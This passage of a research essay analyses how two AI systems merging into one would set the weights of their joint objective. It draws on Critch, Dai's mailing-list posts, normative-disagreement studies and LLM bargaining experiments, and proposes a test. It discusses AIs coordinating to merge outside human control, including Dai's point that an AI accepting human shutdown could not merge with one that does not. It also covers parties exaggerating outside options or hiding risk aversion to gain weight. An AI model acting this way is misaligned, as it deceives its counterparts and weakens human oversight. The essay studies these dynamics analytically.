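Critch shows that, in general, an efficient policy multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party assigned to what the machine has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets the cake. When the parties share the same beliefs, both weights are multiplied by the same factor, so the objective is again a fixed weighted sum.

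The shift can be large even when the disagreement is small. If party 1 assigned 60% probability to each of ten observations and party 2 assigned 50%, party 1's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.86. An estimate of w from the merged system's later behaviour would therefore reflect both the weights the parties negotiated and their forecasting records.

"Efficient" in this result means efficient by each party's own beliefs. If the cake actually looks red half the time, Alice and Bob average 15 each under the bet, less than the 20 they would get from halving the cake. A party that suspects the other has better evidence should update its beliefs instead of betting, and Critch suggests it might even trade some of its weight for the information. He leaves open how to keep the parties honest, since a party could exaggerate its outside option to get a higher starting weight.

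### Why a share of money is not a weight

For the rest of the section, assume that beliefs agree and w stays fixed. Let the parties divide a sum of money, with a share x for party 1, and let each party's utility equal its share. The merged objective is then

w·x + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)·x.

If w is above 1/2, the merged objective rises with x, party 1's share, so party 1 gets everything. If w is below 1/2, party 2 gets everything. At exactly 1/2, every division is equally good. Splits of 60/40 and 99/1 are therefore both consistent only with w = 1/2.

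Intermediate weights produce intermediate splits only if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose utility is the square root of the share. The merged system then maximises w√x + (1 − w)√(1 − x), and at the maximum a little more money for party 1 adds exactly as much as it takes away from party 2:

w/(2√x) = (1 − w)/(2√(1 − x)), which gives x/(1 − x) = (w/(1 − w))².

For a 60/40 split, the left side is 1.5. Its square root is 1.22, so w is 1.22/2.22, or about 0.55. A 92.5/7.5 split gives a w of about 0.78. The first split is close to GPT-5's average result against business students in the property sale, and the second is close to GPT-5 mini's average proposal in the ultimatum game. The table repeats the calculation for other utility functions, assuming each time that both parties have the same one.

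| Utility of a share x | w implied by 60/40 | w implied by 92.5/7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x to the power 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Square root of x | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Logarithm of x | 0.60 | 0.925 |

The weight equals the share only in the last row, and logarithmic utility strangely makes getting nothing infinitely bad. The 92.5/7.5 split fits any weight from an even balance to near-total dominance by party 1, depending on the shape of the utility curve, which the split does not reveal. A researcher could measure the curve by offering the agent gambles. An agent whose utility is the square root of its money would value an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing the same as 25 dollars for certain, while an agent with linear utility would value it the same as 50 dollars.

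In many of the experiments, the models were told to maximise their money or points, which describes linear utility. Two such agents that wanted a 60/40 split after a merger could not get it by choosing w alone. They would have to set w to 1/2 and add a separate tie-breaking rule, which would determine the whole division. Critch proposes changing the utility functions slightly so that the edge of the reachable set curves and the weights determine a single point.

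### One trade, many weights

With several goods, even linear utilities can lead to a sensible compromise, but that compromise only narrows the weights to a range. In the original timber and stone example, party 1 values timber at 2 points a tonne and stone at 1, and party 2 the reverse. The merged system gives timber to party 1 if 2w > 1 − w, which means w > 1/3. It gives stone to party 2 if 2(1 − w) > w, which means w < 2/3. Every weight between 1/3 and 2/3 produces the same trade, in which each party gets all of its favourite good. Merged systems with w = 0.35 and w = 0.65 would divide timber and stone identically, but might divide other goods very differently.

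Adding more goods narrows the range of possible values for w. A good worth a to party 1 and b to party 2 goes to party 1 whenever w is above b/(a + b). If the example also includes coal, worth 3 points a tonne to party 1 and 2 to party 2, the threshold for coal is 0.4. If party 1 gets the coal as well as the timber, w lies between 0.4 and 0.67. If party 2 gets the coal, w lies between 0.33 and 0.4. Someone who watched a merged system settle hundreds of such conflicts could estimate its weight closely.

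Halving both goods and making the trade each give the parties equal gains, so the weighted sum is 150 for halving and 200 for the trade at any w. A merged system with this objective would therefore never choose halving, and an equal split of every good is not a sign of equal weights.

Equal weights also don't imply equal gains. In the version where party 2 values stone at 4 points a tonne, the same reasoning gives timber to party 1 when w is above 1/3 and stone to party 2 when w is below 4/5. At w = 1/2 the gains are 200 and 400. For each party to gain 240, party 1 needs 40 tonnes of stone. Dividing the stone maximizes the merged objective only at w = 4/5, where every division of it scores the same. Equal gains therefore require four times as much weight on party 1 as on party 2, plus a tie-breaking rule that selects this division.

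### Weights depend on the units of utility

All these numbers change if one party's utility is expressed in different units. If we multiply party 1's values in the original example by ten, timber is worth 20 points to it and stone 10, but its preferences are the same. At w = 1/2, the merged system now gives party 1 everything, since 20 is more than 1 and 10 is more than 2. It makes the original trade only if w is between 0.05 and 0.17.

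We cannot tell from a party's choices which units are right for measuring its utility. Harsanyi notes that even two people with identical preferences among uncertain prospects may have utilities with different zero points and scales. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that because the unit is arbitrary, one can build the weights into the units and write the objective as a plain sum. Any merger that gives both parties some weight therefore gives them equal weights in some choice of units. Keeney's function for combining individual utilities into a group utility explicitly requires somebody to compare preferences across people. Keeney discusses who that should be, but two merging AI systems may have no outsider to ask.

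They could agree on a rule for setting the units, but different rules lead to different choices. Suppose the merged system must pick one of two projects. Party 1 would pay 100 dollars for project A and 40 for project B. Party 2 would pay 10 for A and 50 for B. One rule measures utility by what each party would pay. Another scales each party's utility from 0 for no project to 1 for its favourite. The table adds up the two parties' utilities with equal weights.

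| Rule | Project A | Project B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 100 + 10 = 110 | 40 + 50 = 90 | A |
| Scale from 0 to 1 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | B |

Measuring in dollars favours a party with more to spend. The 0-to-1 scale removes that advantage, but it counts a party that hardly cares as much as one that cares a great deal. The scale also depends on which options are available. Suppose a project C is added, worth nothing to party 1 and 250 dollars to party 2. C becomes party 2's favourite, so its utilities for A and B fall to 0.04 and 0.2. The totals become 1.04 for A, 0.6 for B and 1 for C, and the choice moves from B to A, even though C is not chosen. A party that can add or remove options can therefore change the outcome without changing w.

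Choosing the outcome first and working out the weights afterwards avoids this problem. The Nash bargaining solution does not depend on units, and if the gains there are g₁ and g₂, it also maximises a weighted sum with

w = g₂/(g₁ + g₂).

In the original timber and stone example, both gains are 200, so w is 1/2. When party 1's values become ten times larger, its gain rises to 2,000 and w falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. This weight is within the new range, so the trade stays the same. But this approach requires the parties to first accept Nash's solution as the right standard, and they may prefer another.

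### Two standards of equality that do not fit together

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study games in which reasonable standards for choosing an outcome conflict. In one game, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If their choices differ, they get nothing. Choosing B together gives the highest total, while choosing S together is best for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin between these two outcomes gives 3 and 1.5 on average, which is Nash's solution because it has the highest product of payoffs. In a symmetric version, where matching choices give either 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, the conflict disappears because the coin toss is best by every standard that treats the players alike.

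Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where two developers separately train their agents according to different standards of this kind and the agents then fail to cooperate. To measure the damage, they trained small reinforcement-learning agents, not language models, and had agents from separate training runs play each other. Cooperation usually survived in games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In games like the one with B and S, results fell slightly when the two agents had the same standard and steeply when they had different ones. Some agents had no standard written into their training, but separate runs of the same algorithm still settled on different outcomes and then clashed.

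The most detailed figures come from a game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. They can take some coins only by stepping on them together, and these joint coins reward one agent more than the other. Each agent also has coins it can take alone. An agent that maximises the total reward always goes for the joint coins, while an agent that penalises inequality favours letting the less-rewarded player take some coins alone. When the two agents held different standards, they scored 0.12 if the better-rewarded agent was the one maximising the total and 0.92 if it was the other agent, on a scale where 1 is the best result by either standard. The gap probably arose because agents punished what they took for cheating. A better-rewarded agent that maximised the total would treat its partner's solo coins as a violation and retaliate. With the standards swapped, each agent accepted the other's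 behaviour.

The same thing can happen to two systems that both want equality. In the earlier example, party 2 values stone at 4 points a tonne. Suppose both parties now make claims as in the Nash demand game. Party 1 believes in equal gains and claims all the timber and 40 tonnes of stone. Party 2 believes in equal weights on the points as given and claims all 100 tonnes of stone. Their claims on the stone add up to 140 tonnes, so both parties get nothing. If they swapped beliefs, party 1 would claim only the timber and party 2 only 60 tonnes of stone. Both claims could be met, but 40 tonnes of stone would go to waste.

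Agreeing on a weight would not always settle the division. Another standard, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Here, party 1 would get about 12 tonnes of stone, and the parties would gain 212 and 353, or 71% of their respective maximums. Equal gains and equal fractions both require w = 4/5, so two systems could agree on that weight and still disagree about 28 tonnes of stone. According to Stastny and colleagues' comparison, changing the units in which gains are measured does not affect the division under Nash's solution or Kalai–Smorodinsky, but it can under equal gains or the highest total. Two systems that both favour the highest total, with equal weights, could therefore still disagree about projects A and B, because one measures gains in dollars and the other on a scale from 0 to 1.

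As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a set of acceptable standards instead of one. When an agent noticed that its partner was following a different standard and not cheating, it picked again at random from its own set. In the coin game, the mixed pair's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when one of its agents became flexible and to 0.91 when the other did. In the simpler game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common. But these agents knew each other's payoffs and their designers had supplied the standards, so the experiment did not test whether agents could discover a shared standard by themselves.

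An agent that accepts either standard ends up following its partner's whenever the partner accepts only one. Accepting only one standard, like adopting a tough persona, therefore helps an agent only when its partner yields. Developers who expect the other side to yield have a reason to train agents that accept only the standard that favours them. In the stone example, the choice between equal gains and equal weights made a difference of 40 points to party 1 and 160 to party 2, so the parties to a merger would have as much reason to bargain over the definition of equality as over the stone.

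## Whether the experiments predict how AI systems would set merger weights

The bargaining experiments suggest two predictions about merger weights. Some models offer close to half of a sum, and several of the newest ones moved towards equal gains when they could exchange a few price offers. If AI systems did the same in a merger, they would give each other's goals roughly equal weight. But stronger models have also gained more than weaker ones. OpenAI's o3 took a larger share than four other models as both buyer and seller, and Claude Opus 4.5 got better prices than Claude Haiku 4.5. If that pattern held in a merger, the more capable system's goal would get more weight.

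The predictions conflict only when the merging systems differ in capability, since both predict near-equal weights for equally capable systems. Both depend on the assumption that the measured divisions show a stable disposition and not just the effect of a prompt. They also depend on that disposition surviving greater capability and training for results, carrying over from assigned payoffs to a system's own goals, and holding in a single, very large and enforceable bargain.

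### What writers on mergers expect

In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) compared two AIs to two companies that can either trade or merge. To merge, the AIs would build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, then give it all their information and assets. Dai argued that merging would suit AIs better than it suits companies, because each AI would only have to verify, during construction, that the new AI would pursue the agreed function. Any society of AIs might then merge voluntarily into one. Dai did not say what the weights would be.

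A second message, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), describes a merger that a weighted average of utilities would prevent. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the merged AI would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even by a tiny margin, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Dai concluded that an AI should agree only if the merger gave its own goal a chance of close to 50%. A habit of splitting everything equally would fail here, because converting half of the universe into each item would give both AIs a utility of 0.

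The two AIs could solve this problem by making a trusted random draw and then building an AI that pursues only the winner's goal. The odds need not be even, because an AI gains from any merger that gives it a better chance than it would have without one. Suppose that a conflict would give the paperclip AI a 60% chance of success and the staple AI 20%, with a 20% chance that both fail. If the merged AI is sure to succeed, the surplus is 20 percentage points. Splitting it equally gives odds of 70 to 30, which is also the Nash solution. If the paperclip AI takes 70% of the surplus, the odds become 74 to 26. A large bargaining advantage therefore shifts the odds by only 4 points, while the AIs' unequal chances in a conflict shift them by 20, from even odds to 70 to 30. The experiments measure how agents divide a surplus, which matters much less in this example than the disagreement point.

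Different beliefs can also block a merger. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 units of utility, and a try costs a dollar that would be worth 2 units elsewhere. On its own, each AI would try its combination and expect 2.7 units. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect 1.35 units from trying either one, and leave the safe alone, so the two AIs would refuse to merge. Critch's rule avoids this if the contents can go to whichever AI guessed right, because it keeps the two sets of beliefs separate.

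In a later forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The post also suggests that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't. It does not specify the merger weights, just as Critch does not specify the starting weights. Dai's near-even odds are the closest these works come to a forecast, and they are based on what each AI would accept, not on generosity or bargaining skill.

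Agents built on language models might not negotiate merger weights at all. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that only narrow agents can reveal their utility functions to each other, and proposes that language-model agents instead make commitments about their values, covering both the outcomes they care about and the norms they will follow. Such an agreement could settle many conflicts without anything that works as a bargaining weight.

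### Whether the divisions show a stable disposition

Some of the best evidence for stable dispositions comes from *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper on ten open-weight models. In its version of the dictator game, the first player keeps the whole pot if the second player refuses the offer, so a selfish first player should offer nothing. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 did so every time, but the other models often offered close to half, and the size of the pot made no meaningful difference. Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt model to the offers and found that these other models had a stronger dislike of inequality than is typical of people.

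The paper also contains strong evidence against a stable disposition. Cook and colleagues described the same game in three ways. They addressed the model directly as a player, asked it to take the role of "Player A" in a game between two other parties, or asked it to advise Player A. The table gives the offers their regressions imply, as percentages of the pot, for prompts that did not ask for a rationale.

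| Model | Adviser | In the role of Player A | Addressed as a player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5 | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1 | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8 | 43.7 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.6 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3 | 54.0 | 50.9 |
| Phi 4 | 52.3 | 44.9 | 53.9 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8 | 44.3 | 36.1 |
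| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5 | 46.6 | 34.2 |

Gemma 3, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 each made nearly the same offer in every version, so it is fairly accurate to describe each as disposed to offer a particular share. That description does not fit Mistral Small 3.1, which offered 1%, 16% or 44% depending on the wording.

The researchers then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a position worth 100,000 dollars to an institutional buyer at a discount, and gets the full value if the buyer refuses. The payoffs have the same structure, but both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero, and other models' offers generally fell too. That may be sensible, since few people would give an institution a discount out of fairness. But this sensitivity to framing makes mergers harder to predict, because nobody knows whether an AI system would treat a merger more like sharing a windfall or a currency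 trade.

Some of the equal offers may come from a concern that the other player will refuse, rather than from a dislike of inequality. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That concern makes sense in an ultimatum game, but here the proposer does better if the other player refuses.

Cook and colleagues gave seven of the models personas with ordinary biographies, such as a secretary in her fifties. The choice of persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% for each of the other six models. Personas defined by a strong trait, such as "competitive" or "altruistic", had much larger effects in earlier experiments. A model's offers can therefore be stable across biographies and still depend on how the prompt describes the game.

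### Whether it survives capability and training

The capability prediction is well supported on this point. In a comparison of over 30 models, Zhang and colleagues found that more capable agents took more from weaker ones. The best support for the equal-weights prediction is that GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the newest models tested, still moved towards equal gains over six messages.

Training for results could remove that habit. Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning and Reasoning Plus are versions of Phi 4 with further training in mathematics and logic, not bargaining. As advisers, and when the prompt addressed them as players, they offered 18 to 23 percentage points less than Phi 4 did, but in the role of Player A they offered about the same. When researchers trained agents to bargain, reinforcement learning made the agents softer in one study and much tougher in another.

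The capability prediction has a different weakness, because poor negotiators in a tournament have to haggle for themselves. An AI system that knew it haggled badly could instead have a better negotiator act for it, or insist on a formula for the weights. Two systems able to merge would also both need to be capable enough to check the design of a third system, so the capability gap between them might be smaller than the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

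*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models did not consistently do better as buyers in BargainArena, a set of simulated markets. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.257 on average and GPT-4o 1.247, although Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash by 1.381 to 1.044. This is weak evidence about shares of the surplus, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and the score combines the price with whether the buyer got the product it wanted.

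### Whether related systems would merge on equal terms

Two systems from the same developer might seem more likely to treat each other as equals. Most models in BargainArena reached deals more often with models of their own series than with others. GPT-4o did so in four of five markets, and both Gemini 1.5 models did so in all five. GPT-4o mini was the exception. Oh and colleagues suggest that similar training may produce compatible negotiating styles.

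But a deal rate doesn't show which member of the pair gained more. Two related models could agree 95% of the time and still divide every surplus 80 to 20. Even identical copies can divide a surplus very unequally. When Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, the copy playing the buyer took 91%. The BargainArena result might mean that related systems would merge more often, but it is no reason to expect equal weights when they do.

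### From assigned payoffs to a system's own goals

Experimenters told the models what to value, usually money or points. This may resemble real deployments, because developers and users also assign much of what a deployed system pursues. If two companies had their agents merge, each agent would bargain for a goal that somebody had given it. Project Deal, where the stronger model got its users better prices, comes closest to this situation.

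But models may give money away in these experiments because they have no use for it. Araujo and Uhlig's large Llama model offered far less when it advised a user than when it played for itself, as did Llama 4 Scout and both Mistral Small models in the table. A system with a goal of its own might bargain the way these models advise users to, which would undermine the prediction of equal weights. This explanation doesn't fit every model, though, since Phi 4 and OLMo 2 advised Player A to give away about half.

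A model's stated preferences may also predict its behaviour poorly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to elicitation questions, then used the estimates to predict their choices in the final round of several games, where no later moves could affect those choices. In every game, every model earned more for itself than the estimates predicted. If the same gap appeared in a merger, a system that said it valued another's gains as much as its own would still press for a larger weight.

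A more basic objection is that a model might not have a goal that a utility function can represent. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?* that the ability to process complex information is different from having coherent preferences. If a system's choices fit no utility function, the merged objective is undefined, however well the system negotiates.

### A single bargain that is large and enforceable

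Ultimatum and dictator games resemble a merger in that the players decide once, the rules enforce the result, and neither player can build a reputation for later. Cook and colleagues found that the size of the pot made no difference, which is the best evidence that the same behaviour would extend to very large stakes. But four of Araujo and Uhlig's six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew. All these sums were imaginary, and the largest were tiny compared with everything two AI systems might ever own.

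Doubling a sum of money doubles a selfish player's possible payoff, but an AI's progress toward its goal may not scale with its share of resources in this way. The paperclip AI needs 60% of the universe and gains nothing from a larger share. A 59% share would be generous in a bargaining experiment over money, but it would be worthless to this AI.

Enforcement does not guarantee a good agreement either. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) had language-model agents write, negotiate and carry out contracts, in forms ranging from formal code to ordinary language. The agents performed poorly in asymmetric settings, and a merger between unequal systems would be asymmetric. Their poor performance could mean that they missed good contracts, one side lost out, or both, so the result does not favour either prediction.

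The parties to a merger would also have to judge how much a given weight would benefit them over a very long time. Cook and colleagues gave their models a job-search task, in which the model either accepts a wage permanently or waits for another offer. The models' choices were harder to reconcile with consistent preferences, and harder to steer, than their offers in the dictator game. Results from simple divisions may therefore poorly predict decisions with distant consequences.

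### Experiments in which models bargain over values

No published experiment appears to have had language models negotiate the weights of a joint objective that a system then pursued. In the nearest work, *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to resolve moral dilemmas by arguing with a copy of itself. In one dilemma, a hospital has a single ventilator and must choose between a young parent and an elderly scientist. The two copies of Qwen3-14B received opposing personas, such as one that minimises cost and one that maximises quality, and had up to seven turns to agree on a concrete plan.

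Another model scored each plan from 0 to 5 for how well it served "Collective Agency", an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A negotiation without agreement scored zero. After training on 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of personas, the negotiating model resolved conflicts substantially better than one trained without negotiation. But the score did not measure how much of each persona's aim the plan preserved. The experimenters also prompted each copy to take the other's aim into account, so they had partly prescribed the compromise.

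Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, measured more directly which side gives way. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. In one format, two models gave verdicts simultaneously, read each other's explanations, and could revise them over up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first in 46.4% of disputes and later reached agreement in 29.0%. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six disputes, so Gemini must have made nearly all the concessions.

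When the models spoke in turn rather than simultaneously, GPT-4.1 was one of the two that conformed most, and the speaking order strongly affected its verdicts. Estimates from the simultaneous debates would have given GPT-4.1 almost all the influence, but they would not have held when the models took turns. The models had no payoffs at stake, and their prompt told them to seek the correct verdict and not to change it merely to reach agreement. A model that changed its verdict may therefore have been persuaded, rather than conceding something it valued.

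### Whether the systems could compute the weights

Systems able to merge might not bargain over the weights. They could instead calculate them from their utilities with a formula such as the Nash bargaining solution, in which case their habits in price games would not affect the weights.

They would first have to choose the formula, and Nash's solution, equal gains and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can lead to very different divisions. They would then have to agree on what goes into it. Suppose two systems divide 100 units of a resource and each values it in proportion to the amount it gets. With disagreement points d₁ and d₂, Nash's solution gives party 1

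x = (100 + d₁ − d₂) / 2.

If neither party has anything to fall back on, each gets 50. If party 1 falsely convinces party 2 that it could secure 30 alone, party 1 gets 65, so it gains half a unit of the resource for each unit it exaggerates.

The split also depends on attitudes to risk. If party 2's utility is the square root of its amount while party 1's is still proportional, the product of their utilities, x√(100 − x), is largest when party 1 gets about 67. Party 2 would therefore gain by hiding its risk aversion.

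The verification that Dai described would not expose a party that lies about its outside option or its goals. Each party can check that the new AI will maximise the agreed function, but a false claim about an outside option would already have influenced the weights in that function. Lying about goals is riskier, because the merged AI would then pursue the false goal. It might help if the systems could inspect each other's internals, provided their utilities exist in a form that another system can read.

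If a formula sets the weights, the systems therefore bargain over the formula and its inputs instead. A more capable system might do better there too, by arguing more convincingly for a high value for its outside option or for the formula that favours it.

### An experiment that would test the predictions

An experimenter could test the predictions by having agents with measured preferences negotiate a weight, then running a program that carries out the weighted objective. The agents would need real preferences over something the experimenter can deliver, such as how to spend a charity budget. To measure these preferences, the experimenter would offer each model many choices between projects, including gambles, in varied wordings, and fit a utility function to its answers. Only models whose later choices matched that function would take part. Given the gap found in *Jointly Modeling Preferences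 and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, those later choices should include moves in games as well as answers to questions.

Two agents with different utilities would then negotiate party 1's weight, w. The program would spend the budget on whatever maximised the weighted sum of their utilities. If they failed to agree, each would direct a smaller budget alone, which sets the disagreement point. The list of projects should be long and varied enough that a small change in w changes what the program funds.

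Suppose the projects allow any gains g₁ and g₂ for which g₁² + g₂² = 100², measured relative to spending nothing. One agent could then gain 100 while the other gained nothing, or both could gain about 71. The table compares the Nash solution with an agreement on equal weights.

| Condition | w under the Nash solution | Gains under the Nash solution | Gains if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent gains anything without a deal | 0.50 | 71 and 71 | 71 and 71 |
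| Same, but party 1's utility is in units a tenth as large | 0.09 | 71 and 71 | 99.5 and 10 |
| Party 1 would gain 50 without a deal | 0.61 | 84 and 54 | 71 and 71 |

The gains in the second row are in the original units. If the agents settled on a weight of 0.5 in every condition, they would be splitting the weight equally without considering its effect, and in the second row party 2 would lose most of its gain in a deal that looks fair. A weight near 0.09 in that row would show that the agents had accounted for the units. The third row tests whether agents respond to a better outside option, which most models failed to do in earlier experiments.

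To test the capability prediction, the experimenter would pair a stronger model with a weaker one and have each bargain for both sets of preferences in turn. If the prediction is right, the stronger model should secure a larger gain than the weaker one did with the same preferences. Repeating the negotiations with points assigned in the prompt would show whether results from assigned payoffs carry over to measured preferences. An experimenter can't merge everything two systems own, but could make the budget ten or a hundred times larger to see whether the weights change.
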